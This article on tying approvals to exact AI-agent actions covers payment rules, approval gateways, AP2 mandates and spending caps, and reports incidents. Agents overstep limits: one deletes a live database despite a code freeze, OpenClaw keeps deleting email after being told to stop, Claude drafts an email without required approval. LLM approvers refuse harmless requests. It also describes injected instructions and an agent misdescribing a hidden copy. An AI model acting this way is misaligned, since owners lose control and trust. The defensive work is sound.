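Binding an approval makes it valid for only one exact action. European banks already have to bind their customers' payment approvals under a fairly strict rule.

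### The European rule for payment codes

When Maria pays a shop online, her bank may ask her to confirm with a code or in an app. An EU regulation from 2018 sets rules for the code under the heading "Dynamic linking" in its chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*. The bank must show Maria the amount and the payee. The code must be specific to the amount and payee she agreed to, and it becomes invalid if either changes. The EU's banking regulator, the EBA, explains that these rules cover remote electronic payments.

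Suppose Maria agrees to pay €80 to a bookshop, and a thief changes the payee before the money leaves her account. The bank checks her code against the new payee and refuses the payment because they don't match. If the code weren't tied to the payee and amount, it would prove only that Maria was present and willing to make a payment.

The bank must also protect the information on her screen. A code correctly tied to €800 wouldn't help her if the screen showed €80.

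The regulation does not require a particular technology. Its text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible solutions, so a developer can follow the same rule without a bank's equipment.

An approval for an agent has to cover every part of the action. An amount and a payee are enough to describe a bank transfer, but many agent actions have more parts. A token purchase also involves a particular token and a price, and an email has a text and perhaps several recipients.

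### Building the approval field by field

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, constructs an approval of this kind for an agent that publishes a quiz. The same method works for a token purchase. Before Maria's agent asks her anything, it writes out the whole action:

- buy one named token, identified by its address on the network because two tokens can share a ticker symbol
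- spend $5, including the fee
- pay from Maria's wallet
- accept no fewer than 480 tokens

Software then computes a digest of this description, a short fingerprint like the hashes that some networks put in their likes:

digest = H(description)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two descriptions with the same digest. Every program that computes the digest has to write the description in exactly the same way, because "5" and "5.00" are the same amount of money but produce different digests.

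The approval itself has four parts:

- the digest of the action
- the approver, which here is Maria's account
- a nonce, a random number that the software will accept only once
- the times of issue and expiry, which UT Austin sets 15 minutes apart

Just before the purchase, the software confirms that the approval hasn't expired. It then recomputes the digest from the action about to run and compares it with the digest in the approval. Finally, it checks that the nonce hasn't been used before and marks it as used.

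If Maria approves a purchase at 2 p.m. and her agent presents the approval at 2:05 with the same action, the purchase goes ahead. If the agent has changed the amount or the token, the digests differ and the software refuses. The software also refuses if the agent presents the approval again at 2:06, because the nonce has already been used. By 2:20 the approval has expired, so the software refuses it even if it was never used. The software must check the nonce and mark it as used in a single step. Otherwise it could accept two copies that arrive at the same moment, and Maria would pay twice.

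The approver field would have helped when Ash reset its owner's email. Natalie confirmed the reset twice, but both confirmations would have failed if the approval had to name Chris.

A refusal should lead to a new request. The slides advise against stretching an old approval to fit a changed action, and against treating an absent approver as one who has agreed. They also describe a failure from July 2025, when an agent working for the company SaaStr on the coding platform Replit erased a live database despite repeated instructions to freeze the code. The records covered about 1,200 executives and as many companies, though they could be restored. The freeze was only a written instruction, which the model could ignore, and nobody had seen the exact change before it ran. A digest check runs in ordinary code, so the model can't ignore it or get around it by argument.

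### What an exact match can miss

An action can match its approval exactly and still have a different effect if circumstances change after the approval. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this "stale consent". Suppose Maria approves an email to her project's mailing list, and a journalist joins the list ten minutes later. The address, the text and the digest are all the same, but the email now reaches someone she didn't have in mind. The paper proposes that people approve the effect instead of the instruction, and its software does a dry run of risky actions to find that effect. UT Austin has the software look up the final recipients again just before sending.

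The minimum of 480 tokens in Maria's purchase serves a similar purpose. If her approval fixed only the $5, a sudden price rise could leave her with half the tokens she expected.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) shows that separate approvals can also add up to something the user has forbidden. Suppose an owner tells her agent never to send the client list outside the company. On Monday she approves copying the list into a shared folder, and on Thursday she approves making the folder public. Each approval matches its action exactly, but together they expose the list. The paper proposes a ledger that shows the approver what the pending action would complete, given what the agent has already done. When used as a gate in front of the agent, the paper's monitor sharply reduced the number of unsafe effects.

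### A test for approvals

The most detailed study of these questions is *Approve What, Exactly?* by Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026). They compare approvals to logins that ask for both a password and a code from a phone. The code adds security because a thief who has the password doesn't have the phone. They argue that an approval likewise protects an action only if someone who has taken control of the agent still can't produce the approval, and the approval covers exactly the action that runs.

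Typing "yes" in the agent's own chat doesn't reliably show that the right person approved a specific action, because the agent writes the question and anyone in the chat can answer it. If a one-time code from a phone doesn't depend on the action, the same code could be used to approve a different one.

The study breaks these conditions down into seven properties:

1. Independence: nothing the agent controls can read, forge, answer or reuse an approval, or alter the request that the person sees.
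2. Binding: the approval works only for the action that the person approved.
3. Single use: each approval expires and sets off one action at most.
4. Honest display: trusted software writes the request from the action itself, puts any text by the agent in a marked box, and never makes two different actions look the same.
5. Proof: an outsider who has only the person's public key can check that her device signed the approval.
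6. Limited grants: a standing grant covers only actions that match what she approved, except for details that she left open within a limit.
7. Resistance to floods: the agent can't get a yes by sending request after request.

An approval could have all seven and still be a mistake, because a person may read an accurate description of a harmful action and agree to it.

### An audit of ten runtimes

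A runtime is the software that runs an agent, calls its tools and pauses it when somebody has to approve something. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten runtimes. They ran their own test programs against nine and read the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. Two had a second approval mechanism, so the results cover twelve mechanisms. Of the eight for which the team could measure binding, three passed, one was partial and four failed.

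OpenAI's Agents SDK passed because it does not continue a paused run if the details differ from the approved ones. AutoGen passed because its approval gate runs exactly the code the person approved. The software kit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, passed because it keeps the details on the server. Google's ADK passed only partially, because it rejected every mismatched confirmation but somebody who could write to its stored sessions could still change the action.

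LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and one of CrewAI's gates failed because the details of an action could change between approval and execution. The fix for all four is to store the approved action where the agent can't reach it and run that stored copy, whatever the agent sends later.

In five rows, an approval also worked a second time after someone restored the run to an earlier saved state, because the approval had no nonce or expiry of its own. In the seven rows where the team could measure flooding, nothing limited requests. The team also concluded from the runtimes' documentation and code that none of them produces an approval record that an outsider could verify.

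These results are for default settings, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps. They also go out of date quickly. Agno's latest release stopped one kind of repeated execution that earlier releases allowed, but it still let approved details change. OpenClaw may have changed too, since its spring documentation described "always allow" entries that covered a program whatever its instructions, while the team found that entries now depend on the exact instructions and the working folder. The audit left out commercial coding agents such as Claude Code, so it provides no evidence of how well they tie approvals to exact actions.

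### An approval card written from the action

To measure what each property contributes, Kodathala and colleagues built a system that has all of them. A separate computer, the gateway, stands between the agent and everything the agent can affect. When the agent tries to send an email or a payment, the gateway stores the proposed action, computes its digest, and then sends a card describing the action to the user's phone.

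She approves with a passkey, a private key that stays on her device and signs only after she unlocks it, for instance with a fingerprint. The phone signs a code computed from the digest, the request number and a nonce. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and runs the stored action. If the agent sends a different version in the meantime, the gateway does not run it.

The phone doesn't display what it signs. A passkey would sign the code for an €800 payment even if the page showed €80, so the page has to come from software that the agent can't alter. In this system, the gateway writes the approval card from the stored action. The card lists every recipient in its title, makes hidden characters visible, and puts the agent's own explanation in a box marked as untrusted.

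One test shows why the source of the approval text matters. A user asked an agent to send her boss a report, and the agent added a hidden copy to another address but mentioned only the boss in its description. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved the action when shown that description, and all refused when shown the gateway's card, which listed both addresses.

### Results with simulated approvers and language models

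Binding each approval to one exact action worked as designed. When an approval covered a whole session instead, every attempt to change the action afterwards or reuse the approval succeeded, while none succeeded against the full system. This result follows almost directly from how digests and nonces work, so it mainly confirms that the software has no obvious bugs.

Binding can't help, however, if the agent has misled the person about what she is approving. The team tested false descriptions on 609 pairs, each combining a user's task with a harmful instruction planted by an outsider. When the agent wrote the description, the harmful action went through 54% of the time. With the gateway's card, the rate fell to 3%, and the gateway's policy allowed all of those remaining actions without asking anyone.

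The approvers in this test were programs, not people. The first compared the whole card with the task and never overlooked anything. The team calls it an upper bound, and no human approver would be as thorough. The second accepted the agent's explanation whenever it was shown one, and with that approver the card brought no improvement. The rate stayed at 0.54, but it dropped to 0.05 when the team removed the explanation from the card. A developer who expects hurried approvers should probably leave the agent's explanation out.

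The results from language models are better evidence, because some agents already use models as approvers. The 15 models, from nine companies, judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked similar, such as a large payment the user had requested. They caught 30% of the harmful requests when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the card. Every model did better with the card, and the weakest reached 90%.

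However, the models also refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw the card, compared with none when they saw the agent's description. In 88 of the 103 refusals, they objected to dummy text, such as "report placeholder", that the team had used in place of real messages. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. A real deployment would show real messages, though these may well contain other details that a cautious model objects to.

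The experiments also included a card that showed only the amount and the payee, as the European payment rule requires. With this card, a simulated approver that sometimes overlooked details let harmful actions through at a rate of 0.20, compared with 0.06 with the full card. The difference came from details the smaller card left off, such as the text of an email or an extra recipient.

### The second device, floods and what the proofs assume

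Approving on a separate phone had no measurable advantage over approving on a trusted screen on the agent's own computer. The results matched in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed because only the phone version offered an "allow similar" option. The experiments didn't include attacks on the computer's screen, so they had little chance of showing a benefit from the phone. A separate phone would matter if somebody had taken over the computer, or if Maria later had to show a third party what she had signed. *Approval Laundering* (2026) describes a related design, the Verifiable Action Card, that doesn't need a phone. It displays the request in a part of the browser that the agent can't imitate, and checks details such as the recipient and the amount again just before the action runs.

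In a test where the agent tried to use permission for one recipient to reach another, the "allow similar" option cut the success rate of these attempts from 0.20 to 0 with a fairly attentive approver, but raised it from 0.30 to 0.70 with a careless one, because one thoughtless tap also approved later actions. OpenClaw's infinity sign carries the same risk.

Without limits on the number of requests, a flood of them still eventually got a harmful action past the fairly attentive approver every time. Limits reduced this to between 45% and 60% of the time by giving the agent fewer attempts, but they can't make a tired person read more carefully.

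The team also used Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols, to prove that the gateway runs an action only if the person approved it. The proof assumes that the person decides from the card and not from the agent's explanation, that only the device's owner can register the first passkey, and that the page shows the same action that the phone signs. When the team dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found a way to get an unapproved action through. The first assumption is the doubtful one, and it can't be proved mathematically because it concerns what people read.

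The same people designed the gateway, the attacks and the simulated approvers. Each scripted attack used only one technique, and an attacker who combined several might do better. The tests do support ranking binding as more dependable than an accurate card, because binding works whoever the approver is and the card works only if the approver reads it.

### Commands that software can't explain

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, addresses the same problem for coding agents, which run commands on their users' computers. Weng defines a property called Consent Integrity, which has four conditions: trusted software must generate the description of the action from the action itself, the description must include every fact that matters for security, the agent must be unable to interfere with the display or the answer, and no other action may run under that approval.

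Weng built the software that analyses and describes commands and the part that binds the approval by digest. In three tests, the agent tried to run a different command after approval, and the software blocked it each time. Weng presents these tests only as a check that the mechanism works. Weng specified the protected display as a requirement but did not build it. The prototype also relies on the agent being unable to bypass it.

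Describing a command was much harder than binding an approval to it. Weng tried the prototype on 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary programs. It let 10.0% pass silently as harmless, gave an explicit warning for 405 (about 30%), and marked the other 792 as uninspectable, so the user would have to decide without a proper explanation. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 examples of everyday commands as uninspectable.

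The prototype interrupted users more often for everyday commands (95.9%) than for harmful ones (90.0%), so users can learn very little from an interruption about whether a command is harmful. Because the two collections cover different programs, the rates don't show that the prototype is more lenient with harmful commands. Weng traces the trade-off to the software's list of trusted programs, since a longer list means fewer interruptions but more silent passes.

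Weng acknowledges that an earlier version of the prototype passed all of the author's own test cases but missed common kinds of misuse, so the paper relies on outside collections.

Payments are easier to describe than commands. Most people understand a purchase's amount, payee and item, but the effect of a line of code can be hidden in another file. Tying a like to a $5 purchase therefore avoids the hardest part of Weng's problem.

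### Google's signed mandates

In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for AI agents that pay on a user's behalf. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026, and further work on the standard is moving to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action" among the protocol's principles. An agent that treats a like on a friend's post as an order violates this principle.

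AP2 uses signed permissions called mandates. Suppose Maria asks her agent to buy a train ticket and is available to approve it. The railway signs a checkout listing the ticket and its price, and software puts a hash of that checkout into two mandates. The Checkout Mandate proves to the railway that Maria authorised this purchase, and the Payment Mandate proves the same to the companies that handle the money. If the agent attached the Payment Mandate for an $80 ticket to a checkout for a $300 one, the hashes wouldn't match and the payment would fail.

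Maria approves on what AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls a trusted surface, a screen that no language model may control. The railway and the payment company then issue signed receipts, which can be checked against the mandates in a dispute. The commerce standard UCP has an AP2 extension, and UCP's *AP2 Mandates* says that a business that adopts it must not complete a checkout without a mandate.

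Maria can also give permission in advance, for example to buy a certain pair of shoes once they cost less than $100. To do this, she signs an open mandate that states her conditions and names her agent's public key. When the agent finds a match, it signs the final mandates with its own key, and the shop and the payment company check that the purchase meets her conditions. An open mandate is a standing grant, but it is far more precise than the settings page of a tipping app, and other companies can verify it. Its expiry can be a weak point. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, but AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists it as optional.

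Kodathala and colleagues tried their binding attacks on AP2's own code, which rejected every one they ran. But the sample display shows a payee name that the merchant chooses, while the mandate is tied to the merchant's identifier, so two different payees can look the same on the screen. Showing a verified name or the identifier itself would fix this.

A larger problem arises before anyone signs, because shop listings, tool results and messages from other agents all influence what the agent puts into the mandate. Signatures protect a purchase only once the mandate exists. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) listed 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them high in at least one arrangement of the system. No complete public deployment existed, so they built a test version and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026)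 finds the same gap in several related payment schemes, which verify the parties or the documents but don't examine what the merchant tells the agent.

If a misleading listing leads the agent to mistake a $95 pair of shoes for the pair Maria wanted, AP2 will bind the payment to the wrong shoes. She might notice the mistake on the trusted surface. But if she signed an open mandate and went to bed, only her conditions can stop the purchase, and "less than $100" doesn't rule out a $95 pair.

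### Three signals against the seven properties

Nobody appears to have tested likes against these properties, so the scores below are judgements based on how each signal works. The plain like is a heart on an ordinary post. The second signal is a like on a post made for one request, such as "Request 4172: buy $5 of this token from Maria's wallet, fee included. Like before 3 p.m. to approve." The passkey approval is the gateway system described above.

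| Property | Plain like | Like on a purpose-made request | Passkey approval of a card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Partly: only if the agent can't like posts from her account | Partly: same condition | Yes, if the agent can't reach her device |
| Binding | No | Yes, if the like fixes the post's text and software runs the stored action | Yes |
| Single use | No | Yes, if software enforces the request number and the deadline | Yes |
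| Honest display | No: the post may not mention an action | Yes, if trusted software writes the post and she sees all of it | Yes, if the page is honest |
| Proof | Partly: on some networks a signature proves the like but not the purchase | Partly: on some networks a signature ties the like to the request | Yes |
| Limited grants | No: everything depends on the settings page | Not needed, since each request covers one action | Yes |
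| Resistance to floods | No | Only if software limits the requests | Partly: limits help, but floods often still succeed |

A plain like has none of the properties in full. An agent can make sure it pays only once for each like, but it can't infer an amount or an item that Maria never saw.

Most of the improvement comes from creating a post specifically for the approval, because the software can link that post to one stored purchase. This is easiest on a network that includes the post's hash in the like. The benefit disappears if the agent writes the post itself, because Maria would then be approving the agent's description, as the language models did when they missed the hidden copy.

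Using a passkey doesn't guarantee a better score. If Maria's passkey only unlocks a session, her agent can take any action until the session ends, and her signature covers none of those actions. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, this kind of passkey approval stopped none of the changes made after approval. A like on a well-made request would work better for a small purchase.

The main advantages of a properly bound passkey are that it works independently of the social network session and provides proof of approval. Someone who takes over Maria's session on a social network can like request 4172, but can't sign with the key on her phone without having the phone and unlocking it.

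## Limits on amount, recipient and duration

Someone who takes over a user's session can approve a purchase the user never saw, and no check on likes will catch every such case. The user's loss then depends on the limits of the agent's permission: what it may do, how much it may spend, whom it may pay, how often it may act and when the permission expires. These limits work even if nobody can tell whether a like was genuine. A developer can therefore set them by assuming that the next like is fake and asking how much the user could afford to lose.

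### Seven limits and the failures they contain

- Kinds of action: an agent that can only buy tokens can't delete Maria's email, however badly it misreads a like.
- Approved recipients: Bankr's bot sent about $170,000 in tokens to a stranger, and a list of approved recipients would have stopped the payment. Such a list helps only if the agent can't add names to it.
- Amount per action: a $5 limit keeps a misplaced decimal point from turning one like into a $500 purchase.
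- Total per period: a daily cap stops a long run of small false payments that would each pass the limit on a single one.
- Rate: a limit of one purchase a minute gives Maria, or software that watches for unusual spending, time to react.
- Expiry: a permission that ends after 30 days can't cost her anything in the eighth month, when she has forgotten it.
- Revocation: Maria can end a permission as soon as she notices something wrong.

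Businesses that issue payment cards already use most of these limits. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, a business that issues cards through Stripe can restrict them by type of merchant, country, amount per payment and total per period. If the business sets no spending limit, Stripe limits a new card to $500 a day. A card with a $40 weekly limit on fast food can still be used for other purchases unless the business blocks them.

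Spending on a card can exceed its cap because Stripe's running total can lag by up to 30 seconds, and because tips or fees can arrive later. Suppose forged likes trigger one $5 purchase per second on a card with a $50 cap. The tenth purchase reaches the cap, but about 30 more could go through before the total catches up, bringing the loss to about $200. A rate limit of one purchase a minute would prevent the overrun from this delay, because the total would catch up between purchases.

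### Spend permissions on Base

Base offers spend permissions, which enforce a cap and an expiry date outside the agent. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange that developed Base, lists payments by AI agents among the uses in its guide *Spend Permissions*. The user signs a record once, and the agent can then take money within the record's limits without asking again. Base's *Use Spend Permissions* lists the record's fields, shown here with values Maria might choose.

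| Field | What it sets | Maria's choice |
|---|---|---|
| account | The wallet that pays | Her own wallet |
| spender | The only address that may take the money | Her agent's wallet |
| token | The currency | USDC |
| allowance | The most the spender may take in each period | 50 USDC |
| period | The length of a period, in seconds | 86,400 (one day) |
| start and end | When the permission is valid | 30 days from today |
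| salt | A value that distinguishes otherwise identical permissions | A random number |
| extraData | Any further information | Empty |

To withdraw tokens, the agent has to call a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. The contract moves the tokens only if the call comes from the named spender, the permission is still valid, and the amount fits within what remains of the period's allowance. A forged message that can mislead the agent still can't change the allowance set in the contract. Coinbase's *Spend Permissions* (2024) explains that an app can use the permission only to spend the named token, not to take other actions from the account.

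Maria can revoke the permission through her wallet, and the spender can also give it up without asking her. Either step is permanent, so she would have to sign a new permission to start again. The contract enforces the revocation, so it works even if the agent has stopped following her instructions.

The record has no field for a final recipient. Base's *Spend Permissions* documents contract functions that send the money to the spender, so the contract cannot control where it goes after it reaches the agent's wallet. The record also has no field for the amount per payment. The agent can take the whole $50 in one call, and Base's helper code does so if the developer leaves out the amount. The rule of $5 per like therefore exists only in the agent's software, and an attacker who controlled the agent could ignore it.

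A developer can add the missing limits through Coinbase's separate "policies", which cover any type of transaction. However, Coinbase's own infrastructure checks these policies off the blockchain, and they work only for accounts within the developer's Coinbase project. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends keeping hard limits such as caps, approved recipients and time windows as close to the wallet as possible. Other software can then handle harder questions, such as whether an approved recipient is the right one for this payment.

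### Limits that exist only in instructions

A user can also write "never spend more than $50 a day" in her agent's instructions. The agent will probably obey most of the time, but it can ignore the limit, as SaaStr's agent ignored the code freeze, or lose the instruction.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", lost part of her inbox this way. In posts reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), she said she had asked OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to compact the conversation, shortening it to fit the model's limit, and her instruction was lost. The agent began deleting her email, and although she told it several times from her phone to stop, it continued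 until she ran to the computer.

If the agent had been able to read the mailbox but not delete from it, losing the instruction would have done no damage. It would also have helped if she could have cut off the agent's access from her phone, because her messages only added text to the conversation the agent was already failing to follow.

*Agent Contracts* (2026) draws the same distinction for the cost of running a model. Telling an agent how much of its budget remains is only a best-effort measure. The software that runs the agent can enforce a hard limit by checking the total between actions and stopping the agent when the budget is gone, though one expensive call can still exceed the limit. Payments are easier to control because the software can check the amount before sending the money and refuse any payment that would exceed the cap.

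Users can't always tell which kind of limit they have. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents. Twelve of the proposals enforce the user's rules with ordinary code or by asking the user. The Claude chatbot, one of the commercial agents, had a "Needs approval" setting, but in one test it created an email draft without asking and said it had inferred permission from the request. The tests date from May and June 2026, and such products change quickly.

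### How much a forged like can cost

Suppose a forger can send Maria's agent one fake like per minute, and the agent buys $5 of a token each time. Without a cap, it spends $300 an hour. If she notices after three days, it will have spent $21,600, or everything in the wallet if the wallet held less.

If there is also a $50 daily cap that resets at midnight, Maria can lose $200 in three days. The forger starts at noon on Monday, and she notices at noon on Thursday. He takes Monday's $50 in ten minutes, then waits for midnight and takes another $50 on each of the next three days. He gets the daily maximum four times because the three days include parts of four calendar days.

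The worst-case loss is therefore the cap times the number of periods that the attack touches before somebody discovers it:

L = C × k, where k is at most ⌈T ÷ P⌉ + 1

C is the cap, T is the time until discovery, P is the length of a period, and the brackets mean rounding up. If T is three days and P is one day, k is 4. The extra 1 is needed because an attack can begin partway through a period. An attack from 11:50 p.m. to 12:10 a.m. lasts only 20 minutes, but it spans two calendar days, so it can cost $100.

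A rolling window removes the extra period. Before each purchase, the software adds up the spending of the past 24 hours instead of resetting the total at midnight. Maria can then lose at most C × ⌈T ÷ P⌉, which is $150 over three days and $50 over those 20 minutes. The software has to store the time of each payment, and if she spends her $50 on Monday evening, she has to wait until Tuesday evening to spend more.

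Spend permissions use fixed periods, although Coinbase's guide mentions "rolling windows". The contract keeps one total for the current period, and an example from Base shows a 30-day period with a set start and end. An agent could therefore spend the full allowance just before one period ends and again just after the next begins, so anyone who relies on a spend permission should include an extra period's allowance when calculating the most that could be spent.

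Maria can also use the formula to choose a cap. If she checks her wallet once a week and could bear to lose $100, her daily cap should be no more than $12.50, because an attack between checks could span parts of eight days. A cap of $50 a week has the same worst case, because the attack could span parts of two weeks. The weekly cap would let her make ten $5 purchases in one afternoon, while the daily cap would stop her after two. She could also shorten T by having the agent notify her of every purchase. If she always noticed a false one within an hour, an attack could span at most two days, so a $50 daily cap would limit her loss to $100.

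A budget that must be refilled by hand is an even simpler limit. The Noice user who wrote *Mini Apps* usually sets a tipping budget of $10 to $15 and refills it every few days. False likes can cost that user at most one budget, even if they go unnoticed, unless the user refills it without checking the payments.

If Maria uses five agents, each with a $50 daily cap, her losses could reach $250 a day. Stripe lets a business set one limit across all of a person's cards, and a replacement card inherits the old card's limits. Each spend permission has its own allowance, so a user who signs several has to work out the total herself.

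### Small costs that add up

A limit on each action can't prevent harm that adds up over many actions. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed incidents of AI agents overrunning their budgets, all from public reports about 21 software projects. The agents overspent on language model use, but the same could happen with purchases. An agent that keeps retrying a failed task may spend only a few cents per attempt and still cost thousands of dollars before anyone notices. Khan searched only for overruns, so the collection doesn't show how common they are.

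In 11 of the incidents, an agent gave work to several helpers at once, and they overspent their shared budget. In Khan's test of this pattern, an unprotected version exceeded its budget in all 30 runs, while one with a properly locked counter never did. If Maria's agent started four helpers and each saw the same $50 still available, together they could spend $200.

*Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, splits the budget when one agent delegates to another. If the main agent gives a helper $10 of its $50, it has $40 left. An early version accepted negative amounts, so giving a helper −$10 would have raised the main agent's allowance from $50 to $60. The error, which the next version fixed, shows that the code for a limit needs testing as much as the agent does.

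### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Combinations can also do harm even when no money is spent, as with the client list that two separate approvals exposed. An outsider can set up such a combination on purpose. Suppose a user asks her agent to check supplier invoices and send her auditor only the totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user allows that kind of action and has approved that recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file would break her rule that the auditor gets only the totals.

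This example comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, which also tested its ledger on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent, using one of four approval screens, with 20 volunteers per screen. Half of the requests broke the user's rules.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved, out of 120 | Harmless requests approved, out of 120 | Median time per decision |
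|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's rules and a log of earlier steps | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as the log, arranged around their combined consequence | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the study was too small to establish this. After statistical adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests with the ledger than with the log, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, there were 7 harmful approvals out of 30 with the ledger and the same number with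 the log.

Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. The volunteers also knew to look for problems, whereas someone who rarely sees a harmful request may get used to pressing "yes".

The team then let its monitoring software block actions on its own. The software recorded which data went into each file and compared the result of a proposed action with the user's rules. The team tested two small language models as agents, with 120 malicious runs each. Blocking reduced the runs with harmful effects from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other, but each model completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120.

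The most relevant test covered 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. The full monitor caught 69 of them, but only 16 without its running record of those steps. The monitor also needs complete records to work well. When the team withheld some of them and the monitor blocked whatever it couldn't assess, the agent finished only 76.7% of its harmless tasks.

### "Always allow" and permissions that outlive their purpose

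A person who chooses "always allow" is usually trying to finish one task, but the permission stays in place after the task is done. OpenClaw's infinity sign grants this kind of lasting permission, but OpenClaw doesn't save the permission automatically if it can't safely work out which program a command would run. A plug-in can also choose which answers to offer, and OpenClaw rejects any others, so a plug-in that sends money could offer only "allow once" and "deny".

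Many systems give users no clear way to end a permission. Michael and Roesner found that only 6 of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke one later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. The commercial agents generally did better, but users of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, couldn't revoke access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without that access, but an old session still had it when the user returned. As far as the researchers could tell, users could end the access permanently only through the computer's own settings, where available, or by uninstalling the app.

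Default settings can also make a permission last too long. In Base's developer reference, a spend permission's end date "defaults to never". An example from Coinbase sets the end date nearly nine million years away.

Matcha Meta, a service that compares prices across cryptocurrency exchanges, normally requires a separate approval for each trade. Some users had switched that setting off and given SwapNet, a trading service available through Matcha, unlimited permission to move their tokens. According to Matcha Meta's *SwapNet Incident Post Mortem*, attackers exploited SwapNet's contracts on 25 January 2026 and took $13.43 million from 18 users, including about $13.34 million from one of them. The Block's *Matcha Meta users hit in $13.4 million SwapNet contract exploit* (2026) counted 20 affected users and reported that people who had kept the default setting were not exposed.

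No AI agent was involved. The users had granted the permissions themselves, without a cap, and the permissions were still in force when SwapNet's software failed. Revoke.cash, a site for cancelling such permissions, says Matcha has since removed the option to turn off one-time approval. It also advises SwapNet users to revoke unused permissions for an exact amount, because attackers can exploit those too.

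Developers can avoid much of this by tying the expiry date to the purpose. Permission to book a holiday could end when the holiday starts. Tipping has no natural end, so every three months the app could show the user what she has spent and ask her to renew the permission.

### Large tasks and stronger approvals

Tight caps can make agents useless for large tasks. An agent limited to $50 a day can't book a $900 flight. Maria could raise the daily cap to $900, but then forged likes that go unnoticed for three days could cost her $3,600. If she finds the cap annoying enough, she may remove it altogether, as the Matcha users did with one-time approval.

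The agent's authority can rise with the strength of the approval, so she doesn't need one cap for everything. She can keep the $50 daily limit on spending approved by likes and approve the flight separately with a passkey, on a card that names the airline, dates and price. The authority to buy the flight ends once the agent has bought the ticket, and the cap on her likes stays the same.

The threshold for requiring stronger approval should apply to total payments as well as single ones. Otherwise an agent could avoid a $100 threshold by making ten payments of $90. Raising a cap or adding a recipient should also require stronger approval, because otherwise a forged like could remove the limits on what a like can authorize.

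This approach still takes some of the user's time. Michael and Roesner warn that frequent requests tire people and make them more likely to grant too much, so strong approvals work best when they are rare. A company that orders $20,000 of parts every morning would do better with a standing grant for one supplier, with a price limit and an expiry date, much like an open AP2 mandate. The approach works poorly for an agent that has to make large payments quickly to recipients nobody can name beforehand, because its owner has to accept either the delay or a larger possible loss.

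Nobody appears to have published a scale that matches approval signals to actions, so the table below is an original synthesis. It runs from the weakest signal to the strongest, and the amounts are examples for a user who could afford to lose about $200. Several weak signals shouldn't count as a strong one, because someone who can forge one like can often forge more.

| Signal | What it can permit | Limits |
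|---|---|---|
| A number of likes from the public | Choosing which posts or offers to show the user | No spending and no changes to her accounts or files |
| An incidental like without a standing grant | Saving the post or preparing a suggestion for her | No spending, and nothing that other people can see |
| An incidental like under a standing grant | A tip to the author of the liked post | 5 cents each, $1 a day, renewal every three months |
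| A solicited like or tick from the right account | A small purchase from an approved seller, or a change she can easily undo | $5 each, $50 a day in total |
| A solicited signal bound to one exact action | A larger purchase from an approved seller | $50 each, within the same $50 a day |
| A passkey approval of a card written by trusted software | A large payment, a new recipient, a permanent deletion or a change to these limits | One exact action, with an expiry of 15 minutes |

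## What an agent should do when approval is unclear

Suppose that at 3 a.m. Maria's account likes a post about a token. Buying the token would cost $5, the seller is on her list and she has spent nothing that day, so the purchase is within every limit. Her agent can buy the token, ignore the like or ask her. The best choice depends on what is in doubt, how much she could lose and how much a question would bother her.

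### Who sent it, what they meant and what they approved

The agent may doubt that Maria sent the like, since her son could have been using the tablet or a thief could have taken over her session. Asking again in the same app doesn't help, because whoever sent the like can also answer the question. Maria has to confirm another way, such as through a prompt on her phone that needs her fingerprint.

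The agent may instead be sure that Maria sent the like but doubt that she meant it as approval, because the post she liked was a friend's good news. Asking her "Did you want to buy this token?" in the same app is then enough. A fingerprint check wouldn't help, because it would only confirm that she is Maria.

Or Maria may clearly have said yes, but the agent doesn't know to what. She might have typed "ok, go ahead" under a message that proposed both buying a token and making a public announcement. The agent should then show her one exact action and ask whether she approves it. If it only asks "Are you sure?", she could say yes to the announcement and the agent could buy the token.

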